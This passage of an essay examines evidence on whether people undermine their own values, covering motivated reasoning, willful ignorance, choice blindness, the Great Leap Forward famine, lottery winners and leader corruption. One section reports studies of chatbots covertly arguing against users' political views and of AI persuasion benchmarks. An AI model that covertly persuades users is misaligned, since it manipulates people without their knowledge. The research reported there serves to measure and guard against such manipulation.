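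Psychologists still dispute whether the fault lies with the theory or with this way of giving people a choice. Either way, the result weakens the claim that people routinely revise their attitudes to fit whatever they have freely done, which would have strongly supported the pessimists' case. If that claim were true, missing the wedding would itself have pushed Nadia towards thinking that weddings don't matter. There is better evidence that people move towards a position after producing arguments for it. That fits the debating tournaments, where debaters didn't choose their sides and so, according to the standard version of the theory, had little dissonance to relieve.

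### A justification that would pass

People can't argue themselves into any belief they like. In her 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational, and reach it only if they can construct a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. In one experiment, she and Rasyid Sanitioso led students, most of them extraverts, to believe that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed academically. Those who thought introversion was the better trait described themselves as less extraverted than the others did, but they still described themselves as extraverts because they knew too much about their own behaviour to go further.

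The debating results fit this. Few debaters would have known what share of British people disliked the Schengen Area, so they could guess a figure that suited their side. The gap in factual beliefs also varied a lot between motions. It was more than three times the average for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and it went in the opposite direction for two others.

Kunda's limit protects people less when the facts are unclear. A passable case can be made either way on whether a friend minds, whether a child is happy, or whether one more year of hard work will be worth it. The limit may also protect clever people less, since they can construct a passable case for more conclusions. The experienced debaters are some evidence against this, because they were presumably better at building arguments and yet were less biased about facts.

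### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid learning a fact that they would find hard to argue with. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and getting $5 each. About three quarters gave up a dollar and chose the equal split.

In another version, a coin toss decided beforehand what the stranger would get. Either the payments were as before, or the stranger would get $5 from A and $1 from B, which made A better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out which, for free, but about 44% didn't. Among people whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, the share who chose the fair option fell from 74% to 37%. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some people hadn't bothered with an extra click, so they had every chooser open one of two folders,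 whether or not the chooser wanted to know. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share who chose the fair option still fell, from 78% to 22%, though only 27 people were making choices.

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled experiments with 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they were simply told. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people who chose to find out were 7 points more generous than people who got the information by default. So generous people are more likely to look, and some of those who don't would have been selfish anyway.

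It is also doubtful that most of the people who don't look are protecting a flattering picture of themselves. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) tested this with a control version in which the chooser divided money between two strangers and got nothing from either option, so ignorance couldn't excuse selfishness. Many people still didn't look. Comparing the two versions in four studies, Exley and Kessler estimated that concern for one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. Laziness, inattention and confusion may account for much of the rest. If 40% of people avoid the information and a third of those do it for their image, roughly one person in seven avoids it for that reason.

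The share of people who stay ignorant also depends heavily on the setting. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that it ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In an experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to learn the payments, and fewer still when they would learn them unless they opted out. But when ignorance is no use as an excuse, people readily seek information even if the default is not to receive it, which suggests that some of the avoidance is strategic.

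Whether these people fail by their own values depends on what they wanted from fairness. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves. If someone only wants to avoid appearing unfair, not clicking gets her both the extra dollar and a clear conscience, and she hasn't failed by her own standards. But she may care about treating others fairly and use her clear conscience as a sign that she has. In that case, not clicking lets her keep a clear conscience without treating the stranger fairly, which is a small proxy failure. She won't regret it because she never learns what happened to the stranger. A researcher could find out which kind of person she is by telling her the outcome afterwards and asking whether she wished she had looked.

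Turner expects people to use foresight to protect what they love. Someone who doesn't click because she expects the answer would oblige her to give up a dollar is also using foresight. She is protecting whatever she cares about most at that moment, and here that isn't the stranger. But most people in these experiments did look, and only a minority of the rest seem to have avoided looking on purpose.

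### Defending answers they never gave

The best evidence that people's stated values themselves can shift comes from an experiment that used a conjuring trick. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. The statements were general principles for some people and current controversies for others. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page, which reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

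Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They didn't suspect a trick, and usually assumed they had misread the question. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. The researchers then asked three raters, who didn't know the original answers, to judge transcripts of the explanations. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

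People had opinions on at least some of these questions. The researchers left out answers at the neutral midpoint, and the average reversed answer moved by more than four points on the scale. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Politically active people noticed more often, but only when the statements were about current controversies.

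The participants may have treated the form as a reliable record and worked out from it what they must think. Accepting the reversed view doesn't show that they would have acted on it. Later studies of lasting effects have had mixed results. In experiments published in 2018, Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues asked people to rate the same political issues again a week later. Attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and considerably more so among people who had also explained them. But an Argentine version, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in how people intended to vote. Its participants were also less confident in the false answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the switch, so they may have kept some of their original view.

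If values can change like this, the change is the hardest kind for Turner to deal with, because a person can only guard her values if she has a reliable idea of what they are. To check whether she still wants what she used to want, she has to compare her present feelings with a memory, and these participants often failed to notice that a record only a few minutes old was wrong. Reflective endorsement doesn't help much either, since the people who thought up reasons for the false answer moved furthest towards it. Still, it took a forged form to produce the effect, and outside an experiment, friends, habits and past commitments remind a person of what she used to think.

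### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People's views might also drift without their noticing if someone else supplied the arguments a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

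This puts a rough upper limit on how far unnoticed argument from outside shifts people's views, at least on one policy over two months. Users presumably heard the arguments while thinking about something else, and those who seldom raised the subject would have heard few of them. Open persuasion had a much larger effect, but people know it is happening and can ask afterwards whether they were right to be convinced. Such large effects aren't unusual for chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. In another experiment (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*), conversations with a chatbot reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but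 didn't strengthen anyone's beliefs, even when the chatbot was trying to. Debaters, by contrast, became more confident in the side they argued for.

People are harder to persuade when they know that someone is trying to change their minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), warning people that the chatbot intended to do this reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The debaters had an equivalent warning, because they knew that their side was chosen at random and that their job was to argue for it, but their beliefs shifted anyway. People may be worse at discounting arguments they thought of themselves.

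## The Great Leap Forward

Between 1958 and 1961, Chinese officials argued for the Great Leap Forward, the state carried it out, and tens of millions of people starved. A debater who comes to believe her own speech does little harm, because nobody acts on it.

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. At the time, about 80% of its people worked on farms. In 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, he also meant to reach communism before the Soviet Union did.

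Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, say the famine killed more people than any other in history. They cite estimates of 16.5 million deaths from Ansley Coale (1981), 30 million from Judith Banister (1987) and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter (2010). Records from the period are poor, so researchers have to estimate how many deaths went unregistered and how many of the dead would have died without the famine.

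### Steel, yields and quotas

Mao wanted China to be strong, and he judged strength partly by steel. In a speech in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he answers critics of his "bold advances" by pointing out that Chiang Kai-shek, whom the communists overthrew, left only 40,000 tons of steel after twenty years. In another, he says China might be making 30 to 40 million tons a year within three years, up from about 5 million in 1957. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), 41 million people, about a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million of them went into rural iron, steel and other heavy industry. Villagers melted down pots and tools in small furnaces, and much of the metal was useless.

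In June 1958, officials at a commune in Henan province reported a wheat yield of 15 tonnes per hectare. Mao put the usual yield in the north at the equivalent of less than one tonne. Officials elsewhere competed to beat the record and called their claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By late September the claimed wheat record had reached 64 tonnes per hectare, and officials in Guangdong had claimed 453 tonnes of rice per hectare, about 60 times what Chinese farmers average today. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data overstated their 1958 harvests, Jilin by 13% and Shandong by 308%. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the national harvest figure was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959.

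China's leaders acted on these reports. For a while they worried about what to do with so much grain. Mao suggested planting less of it, and the area sown fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. That year China's net grain exports reached 4.2 million tons, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s.

False harvest reports led to hunger through the procurement quota. Every autumn the state took grain from the communes to feed the cities, pay for foreign equipment and fill its reserves. It told local officials to collect 80 to 90% of each village's surplus, the grain it had grown beyond its needs. Officials who had reported a surplus that didn't exist therefore had to take grain the village needed. The state's take rose by 40% between 1957 and 1959, while output fell by 13%. When villages couldn't deliver, officials accused farmers of hiding grain. They ransacked homes,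 detained heads of households and withheld rations.

### Peng's letter

The party's leaders met at Lushan in July 1959. Li Rui, who was there, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he expected the meeting to correct the radical policies. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter pointing out the Leap's shortcomings. Mao circulated it among the top leaders, and Peng then lost all his positions of power, according to the abstract to a published translation of the letter (Peng, 1959). His supporters also lost power.

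Mao understood part of the problem. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, he complained of comrades who wanted to hear only good things, and advised them to listen. On 2 August he called the high targets a Buddhist idol that the party had set up for its own worship and now had to break, which is a fair description of Goodhart's law. But in the same talk he said that people who asked for freedom to speak wanted the freedom to break down the party's general line. By September Peng was writing to thank Mao for his patience and calling the party's criticism of his mistakes "absolutely necessary".

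Most of the deaths came later. The state collected its grain around November, village stores ran out early in 1960, and mortality peaked that spring. Fan and colleagues put deaths from hunger at over four million in 1959 and over ten million in 1960. Nobody can know whether the leaders would have cut the quotas if Mao had listened to Peng, but they had several months to do it.

They also had few other ways of finding out. The government had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage. It controlled the press, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

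### Why the fertile provinces starved

Meng and her colleagues calculate that villages kept enough of the 1959 harvest to provide an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they think necessary to prevent mass deaths. They acknowledge little evidence on how few calories people can survive on. County records from He and Wu also suggest that villages kept less grain, under 165 kg per person a year on average, or at most about 1,600 calories a day. On either estimate, the amount varied widely between places.

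Strangely, provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, which wasn't true in ordinary years. The economists found much the same in 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990. That makes it unlikely that falsified death records explain the result.

Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from fertile regions and fixed the amount before the harvest. Suppose that a person needs 200 kg of grain a year, that each province's quota is everything it expects to grow above that, and that the harvest then comes in 20% short everywhere. (These figures are invented.)

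| Grain per person | Fertile province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 kg | 220 kg |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 100 kg | 20 kg |
| Actual harvest | 240 kg | 176 kg |
| Left to eat | 140 kg | 156 kg |

The fertile province has less to eat even though it grows more. If officials had recalculated the quotas after the harvest, they would have taken 40 kg per person from the fertile province and nothing from the poor one, leaving 200 kg and 176 kg per person. Meng and her colleagues roughly estimate that quotas of this kind account for 32 to 43% of famine deaths. The mechanism works even if every official reports honestly, because it requires only a harvest well below what planners expected.

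### Ambition and fear

The best-known study of officials' motives, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011), is now in doubt. It compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members, a rank below. As *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) explains the reasoning, alternates had more to gain by impressing Mao because they could hope to become full members, while full members had little chance of joining the Politburo, a group of about 20 people, most of them veterans of the revolution. Kung and Chen found that excess procurement was about 3% higher in provinces under alternates, and that rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

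The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that "make the core findings unreliable", and adds that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already compared officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and found a gap in procurement three times the gap between all alternates and all full members. This supports the idea that ambition mattered, but Kung also co-wrote the original article, so it would be unwise to rely on any of these percentages.

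The evidence on fear is more detailed. In 1957 and 1958, the Anti-Rightist Campaign punished nearly half a million people who had criticized party policies, many of them officials. The researchers He and Wu found the number of victims in 1,389 counties, which averaged 180 each. During the Leap, a county at the 75th percentile, with 226 victims, was 11 percentage points more likely than one at the 25th, with 55, to have so much grain taken that villagers had less than a basic ration. Its death rate was also about 8% higher. Counties with many and few victims had not been diverging before 1957. However, local histories often leave out such victims, and the study is still a draft.

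Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, report that Beijing itself set unrealistically high yield targets for counties, which varied by location. They compared counties near the boundaries between areas with different targets and found that the radical targets led to excessive procurement and famine.

### Whose values failed

The state's procurement system is a clear Goodhart failure. A quota was a proxy for the grain a village could spare, and it stopped matching that amount in two of the ways Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Recording a larger harvest doesn't grow more grain, which is causal Goodhart. Past harvests predict the next one well only while farming continues much as before, so a quota based on them fails when a fifth of the workforce leaves the fields, which is extremal Goodhart. Both failures can occur even if nobody mistakes the quota for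 what the village can spare.

Unlike the managers in Choi's experiments, local officials apparently hadn't lost sight of the difference between a measure and its aim. Fan and colleagues compared how much grain each province sent elsewhere, which Beijing decided, with how much procured grain was sold back to villages, which provincial officials decided. Beijing didn't systematically spare the provinces with the worst famine until 1961, but by 1959 provincial officials were already selling more grain back where the famine was worse. So they knew that people were starving while they reported good harvests.

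An official who inflated his figures was usually protecting his job, and perhaps his freedom, and he may have been right that he would lose both if he told the truth. If so, he had not failed by his own values at that moment, though he may have if he cared more about his neighbours than his own safety. The officials were also in something like the trap that Bursztyn's students described, since a modest claim looked disloyal only because others were making wild ones. After the famine, the government blamed local officials and let peasants punish them, so some lost the safety they had lied to protect.

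The peasants had almost no choice. They couldn't leave their villages or keep or sell their own grain, and they ate what the communal kitchen served. Some illegally hid grain or ate unripe crops in the fields. Their deaths are evidence that pursuing a proxy can harm other people, not that people Goodhart their own values.

Mao is the one person who might have Goodharted his own values on a large scale, because he chose the targets and cared about what they stood for. By 1961 the government had sent newly recruited industrial workers back to their villages, abandoned the more extreme forms of collective farming and begun importing more grain than it exported. If he wanted a strong industrial country, he had set that goal back, and his remark about the idol suggests he partly knew it. Fan and colleagues think he also fell for wishful thinking. A boss who knows his subordinates flatter him can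 discount what they tell him, but Mao evidently didn't discount it enough.

On another reading, Mao got much of what he wanted most. He punished Peng for saying roughly what Mao himself had conceded about the targets, which suggests that he valued his authority more than accurate information. He remained party chairman until he died in 1976. Kung describes the Leap as the "well-intended policies of a dictator", but some historians reject the view that the deaths were merely an unintended result of bad planning. If Mao cared little about peasants' lives, he was willing to accept their deaths in pursuit of his aims. His conduct fits both readings, and his speeches don't show which is right, because he made them to win an argument.

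### One need crowding out the others

In *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* (2018), the psychologist Arie Kruglanski describes a theory of extremism that would explain how someone could sacrifice so much else he cared about for one aim. In his theory, people have several basic needs, including food, safety, close relationships and respect, which usually restrain one another. A hungry person who also cares about her health won't eat just anything, and an ambitious person who also wants a family goes home in the evening. In a state of motivational imbalance, one need becomes so strong that it suppresses the others, and people start to consider actions they would otherwise rule out.

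Catalina Köpetz, Kruglanski and two colleagues tested this in 2011 with students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight. The researchers strengthened some students' commitment to enjoying food, then asked all the students what they might have for lunch. The students with the strengthened commitment listed more foods than the others, and the additional foods were tastier and more fattening. A further experiment indicated that their lists were longer because they had suppressed the goal of losing weight.

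Hungry flies similarly tolerate more bitter contamination in their food than they otherwise would. But in animals the imbalance usually ends once they satisfy the need. Kruglanski thinks people can sustain it for years if a story connects some action with winning respect, and if friends and relatives believe the story and admire those who act on it. In violent extremism, the dominant need is the quest for significance, the wish to matter. He expects extremists to be rare because neglecting other needs is distressing, though he allows that a majority may join in during a war.

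Thinking of more fattening lunches is very different from starving a province, and the theory's claims about significance are hard to test. Kruglanski counts revenge, devotion to a leader, the rewards of paradise and a salary as routes to significance, so it is hard to imagine a motive that wouldn't fit. Imbalance also isn't always a failure. ISSEP's *Living on the Edge* describes a book that applies the same theory to both terrorists and Nobel laureates.

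The claim that needs restrain one another is more useful, because it identifies something the Leap lacked. Within one person, hunger interrupts ambition, but in China the ambitious people were not the hungry ones, and the state had closed most of the channels through which hunger in the villages might have restrained the leaders' plans. Even if each leader had a normal set of needs in reasonable balance, the system would still have behaved as if it had only one need.

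### Offers that make people angrier

Some people hold a value so firmly that they refuse to weigh it against anything, which would seem to make the value especially dangerous. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied such sacred values by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed compromise on the issues in question, such as land, sovereignty over Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return. Some also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify compromise. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

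The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version had settlers giving up 99% of the West Bank for peace. The sweetened version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The symbolic version instead added that Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

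The sweetener reduced anger and support for violence among people who opposed the deal without being absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Promising a life free from war instead of money, as some versions did, didn't help either. A symbolic concession did help, although it was designed to bring no material benefit. It cut the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violent resistance to about a quarter, and roughly halved the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack. The Library of Social Science (2018) quotes Atran as saying that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

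These are answers to survey questions about hypothetical deals, so they show what people say they would support. They suggest that a sacred value works differently from a production target. Someone who refuses to sell land at any price is following a rule about what she may not trade, rather than trying to accumulate as much land as possible, and an enemy's apology can change how she feels about breaking that rule. She may still fail by her own values if she turns down peace but also wants her children to be safe. Her mistake would then be refusing a trade, whereas Mao's government made far too many, giving up farm labour, sown land and finally food for tonnage and exports.

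### What the Leap required

Pessimists about human values can fairly say that the Leap shows how much damage people can do by pursuing proxies, and that most of the people involved were ordinary. Meng and her colleagues point out that over 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century happened in economies without markets, including those in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the North Korean famine of the 1990s, which makes it hard to blame the Leap's damage entirely on Mao's character.

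The Leap also suggests that institutions caused much of the harm. It needed a state that could ban private trade, stop people from leaving their villages, control the news and punish anyone who objected. The recovery didn't depend on anyone acquiring better values. After the central government began nationwide relief in early 1961, deaths fell from over ten million in 1960 to about two million, even though villages on average kept less grain in 1961 than in any of the previous three years.

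Results also varied between provinces that shared an ideology. According to He and Wu, the average death rate rose by about 30 per thousand in Anhui and Sichuan but changed only modestly in Shanxi and Jiangxi, which had the same party and slogans. Outside such states, most people who hold an ideology never cause anything close to this kind of harm. Ginges and Atran, who study people willing to die for a cause, describe the part of a population that a sacred cause moves to violence as "usually small".

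## Lottery winners and rulers

Pessimists suspect that most people are moderate largely because they never get the chance to do what Mao did. If so, people whose means suddenly grow should start to overdo things. Extremal Goodhart suggests the same, because more money or power gives people options far outside the range in which their proxies worked.

Comparing rich or powerful people with everyone else can't show whether wealth or power changed them, because they may have been different already. Lotteries are more useful, since chance decides who gets the money.

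### Prizes in Sweden

The economists David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and Robert Östling, with co-authors, have matched the players in several Swedish lotteries to official records. They compare people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. In one lottery, people with winning scratch cards go on a television show and draw a second ticket that decides the size of their prize. Another gave prizes to holders of a type of savings account that half the population had in the late 1980s, so its players weren't just keen gamblers.

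In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 lottery players. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell at once and stayed lower for more than ten years, mostly because winners worked shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. Spread over twenty years with modest interest, the prize would be worth about $8,400 a year, while the winner gave up about $1,500 a year in pay before tax. Winners may have kept earning after they had enough, which Hsee calls mindless accumulation, or they may have liked their jobs or wanted to leave something to their children.

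If extra money let people indulge their worst habits, winners of larger prizes should smoke and drink more. For *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist (2020) surveyed 3,344 players five to 22 years after the draw. The table shows the change per $100,000 won, in standard deviations. The confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

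| Outcome | Change per $100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes smoked | −0.006 | −0.038 to 0.026 |
| Risky drinking | 0.003 | −0.027 to 0.033 |
| Exercise | 0.001 | −0.029 to 0.032 |
| Healthy diet | −0.007 | −0.040 to 0.026 |
| Index of health conditions (higher is healthier) | −0.003 | −0.033 to 0.027 |
| Health as the winner rates it | 0.013 | −0.017 to 0.043 |

None of these effects differs reliably from zero. Even at the top of the range for drinking, a $500,000 prize would raise drinking by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, assuming the effect grows in proportion to the prize. However, the survey would have missed any excess confined to the first year after the win, and the players were 48 on average when they won, an age at which most people's habits have settled.

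In an earlier study of the same players, the economists found that winning improved life satisfaction, though not happiness or mental health. Satisfaction with finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000 won (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.091), and the improvement lasted more than a decade. The winners had mostly spent the money slowly, so by their own standards they seem to have used it reasonably well.

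Other results from the Swedish lotteries are similar. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) found that the prizes had no effect on winners' death rates, and perhaps slightly reduced their use of sleeping pills and anxiety drugs. The winners' children did no better or worse at school. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues), winners of bigger prizes had slightly more criminal convictions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

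Winners in Florida managed their money less well. Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba reported in 2011 that people who won between $50,000 and $150,000 were half as likely to go bankrupt in the next two years as people who won small prizes. Three to five years after the win, they were more likely to go bankrupt, by enough to cancel the earlier gain. Many of them apparently missed a chance to get out of debt for good, and may well regret it. But the money didn't leave them worse off than the small winners, contrary to the popular story of the ruined jackpot winner.

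### Cash for poor households

*Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2017) reviewed 19 studies of programmes that gave cash to poor households in Latin America, Africa and Asia. On average, the transfers reduced spending on alcohol and tobacco by 0.176 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.350), although officials in many countries worry that poor people will spend the money on alcohol.

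Two unusually large estimates from Nicaragua account for most of that reduction. When Evans and Popova removed them, the average shrank to −0.016 (−0.039 to 0.006), and when they used only randomized trials it was −0.019 (−0.045 to 0.008). So the transfers probably didn't increase spending on drink and tobacco, and it is doubtful that they reduced it. An earlier version of the review found only two studies with a significant increase. Neither was an experiment, and both increases were small.

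Some households want to spend less on alcohol and tobacco. In a survey in Hyderabad, India, 28% of households named at least one expense they would like to eliminate, and 44% of those, or about one in eight of all households surveyed, chose alcohol or tobacco. Drinking more would have gone against these households' own values, and the extra money doesn't seem to have led them to do it. A lump sum can also give people a better use for their money, such as opening a small shop.

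The programmes weren't a pure test of what people do with money, though. Many paid mothers rather than fathers, or required families to send their children to school. In Zimbabwe, staff told recipients not to waste the cash on drinks. Recipients who heard such advice might also have under-reported their drinking to interviewers.

### Payday among drug users

An average can hide a minority whom money harms. In Vancouver, the government pays all welfare recipients on the same day each month. *Integrated knowledge translation to strengthen public policy research* summarizes many years of research showing that after these payments, people who use illegal drugs take more drugs in riskier ways and have more overdoses, violent incidents and emergency visits. In California, Carlos Dobkin and Steven Puller reported in 2007 that drug-related hospital admissions were more than a fifth higher in the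 first five days of the month, when disability payments arrive.

Some of these people were failing by their own values, since they had presumably chosen treatment and then gave it up when they had cash. *Impact of welfare cheque issue days on a service for those intoxicated* cites Canadian findings that, around payday, patients were more likely to leave a specialist HIV ward against medical advice and a detoxification service had more empty beds.

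It is hard to say how much of the harm comes from the money itself. The payments are small, regular and expected, and recipients need them for food and rent. When everyone gets paid at once, dealers know when to turn up and friends have cash too. *Protocol of the impact of alternative social assistance disbursement on drug-related harm* describes a trial, planned for 273 people, that paid some participants on different days from everyone else and split others' payments in two. Lindsey Richardson and colleagues reported in 2021 that people on the new schedules were less likely to increase their drug use around the usual payday, but the changes didn't reduce every kind of harm.

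### Leaders with followers

Extra money mostly gives people more choice about their own lives, while power also lets them decide what happens to others. A leader who enriches himself at his followers' expense may be getting exactly what he wants. His behaviour is therefore evidence about whether one person's values would produce a world that other people could accept, but it doesn't show that people Goodhart their own values.

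Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested whether power corrupts by assigning it at random (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015). In their first experiment, they appointed 162 Swiss business students as leaders and made other students in the same room their anonymous followers. A leader with one follower could leave the payments at 220 points for herself and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by reducing the follower's payment by 60. Everyone received real money for their points.

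Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that paid the leader another 150 points and cost the followers 180 in total. With one follower and three options, leaders had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. The chance rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the fourth option, and 78% with both.

There is an innocent explanation for part of this. The followers' total loss stayed the same, so three followers lost 20 points each instead of one losing 60. A leader who cares how badly she hurts any one person would take the money more readily from three people, without having become any worse. The same could be true of a leader who chooses the fourth option, since it is a bigger temptation.

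The second experiment is more informative about people's own standards, because the researchers asked everyone before the game what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers showed all the leaders this result. Each of the 168 leaders then played fifteen rounds, starting with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten rounds the same 72 also got the fourth option.

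Among leaders who hadn't named the selfish option beforehand, 81% of those with extra power chose selfishly at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of the rest. The estimated chance that a leader with extra power would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for the others it stayed at about 14%. Students who scored higher on a test of honesty were less selfish at the start, but their scores didn't predict who would resist the extra power.

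Most leaders broke a standard they had recently endorsed, and power made this more likely. Some may not have failed by their own values, because they had described what a responsible leader should do and may never have planned to be one. More than half of the leaders without extra power also broke the standard, so a modest temptation was enough.

### Three explanations for bad leaders

Power may change what people value, or it may reveal what they already valued by letting them act on it. Alternatively, people with worse values may be more likely to seek power and get it. The distinction matters for the argument about AI because only the first explanation involves a person's values changing as their means grow.

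Bendahan and colleagues favour the first, and describe it with a simple formula. A leader's satisfaction is

L + l·x − c·max(x − n, 0)

where L is what she starts with, x is how much she takes, l is her gain from each unit, n is the most that the group would accept, and c is the guilt she feels for each unit beyond that. If l is 5 and c is 6, she stops at n, because going further costs her more in guilt than she gains. If power lowers c to 4, she takes as much as she can. On the second explanation, c was 4 from the beginning, and power only gave her something worth taking. The experiments fit either account, but not the third, because chance decided who became a leader.

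The first two explanations can both be true. Mead et al. (2018) point out that not everyone misuses power, and found that giving people power made them feel more entitled if they already had high testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues also found that power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone. That result needs a larger test, because it is based on the 72 leaders who got extra power, and men's testosterone levels were more than five times as high as women's.

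Selection into government can favor dishonest people or honest ones. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had students in Bangalore, India, roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in Denmark, where honest students preferred public service. The likely reason is that Indian government jobs offered more chances to take bribes than Danish ones.

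### Rulers without checks

Leaders in laboratory experiments control only a few dollars, so it helps to compare them with people who run towns and countries. Brazil's federal government has audited towns that it chose by lottery. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used the audits to compare mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who were legally barred from running again. Those who could run again misused 27% less money. Mayors in their last term had also had more time to learn how to steal, which the economists tried to account for. The result suggests that many politicians behave well partly because voters can remove them.

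Presidents sometimes try to get rid of such checks. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) found that, across 106 countries since 2000, about a third of presidents who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay on. Some of those who left might have stayed if they had thought they could. Other presidents have plainly chosen to go, as Nelson Mandela did in 1999, when South Africa's constitution would have allowed him a second term.

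A single ruler's career rarely shows which explanation is right. Robert Mugabe came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980, preached reconciliation with his former enemies and expanded schooling. By the time the army removed him in 2017, he had rigged elections and presided over the collapse of the economy. Power seems to have changed him, but his troops had already killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland by the mid-1980s.

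Leopold II of Belgium is a clearer case, because he had limited and unlimited power at the same time. As king he had to work with a parliament, which restricted child labour in 1889 and extended the vote in 1893. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession, without a parliament. His agents there took hostages and forced villagers to collect rubber, and historians' estimates of the deaths run into the millions. Neither age nor time in office can explain the difference, since he ruled both countries at once. His contempt for Africans probably explains some of it, but Belgians also had a parliament to limit his power, so they didn't have to rely on his goodwill.

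Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied what happened to economic growth when a national leader died in office from illness or accident. Growth often changed after the death of an autocrat, for better or worse, but they found no such pattern in democracies. When a ruler faces few checks, a country's fortunes depend much more on that ruler's aims and abilities.

None of this shows that rulers fail by their own values. A dictator who keeps his palaces until he dies may have got what he wanted. Others stay in power because they have made too many enemies to leave safely, a problem they may have created themselves. Mao is one of the better candidates for a ruler who ruined his own aims, because he set back the industry he wanted.

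### Wei Dai on unfamiliar situations

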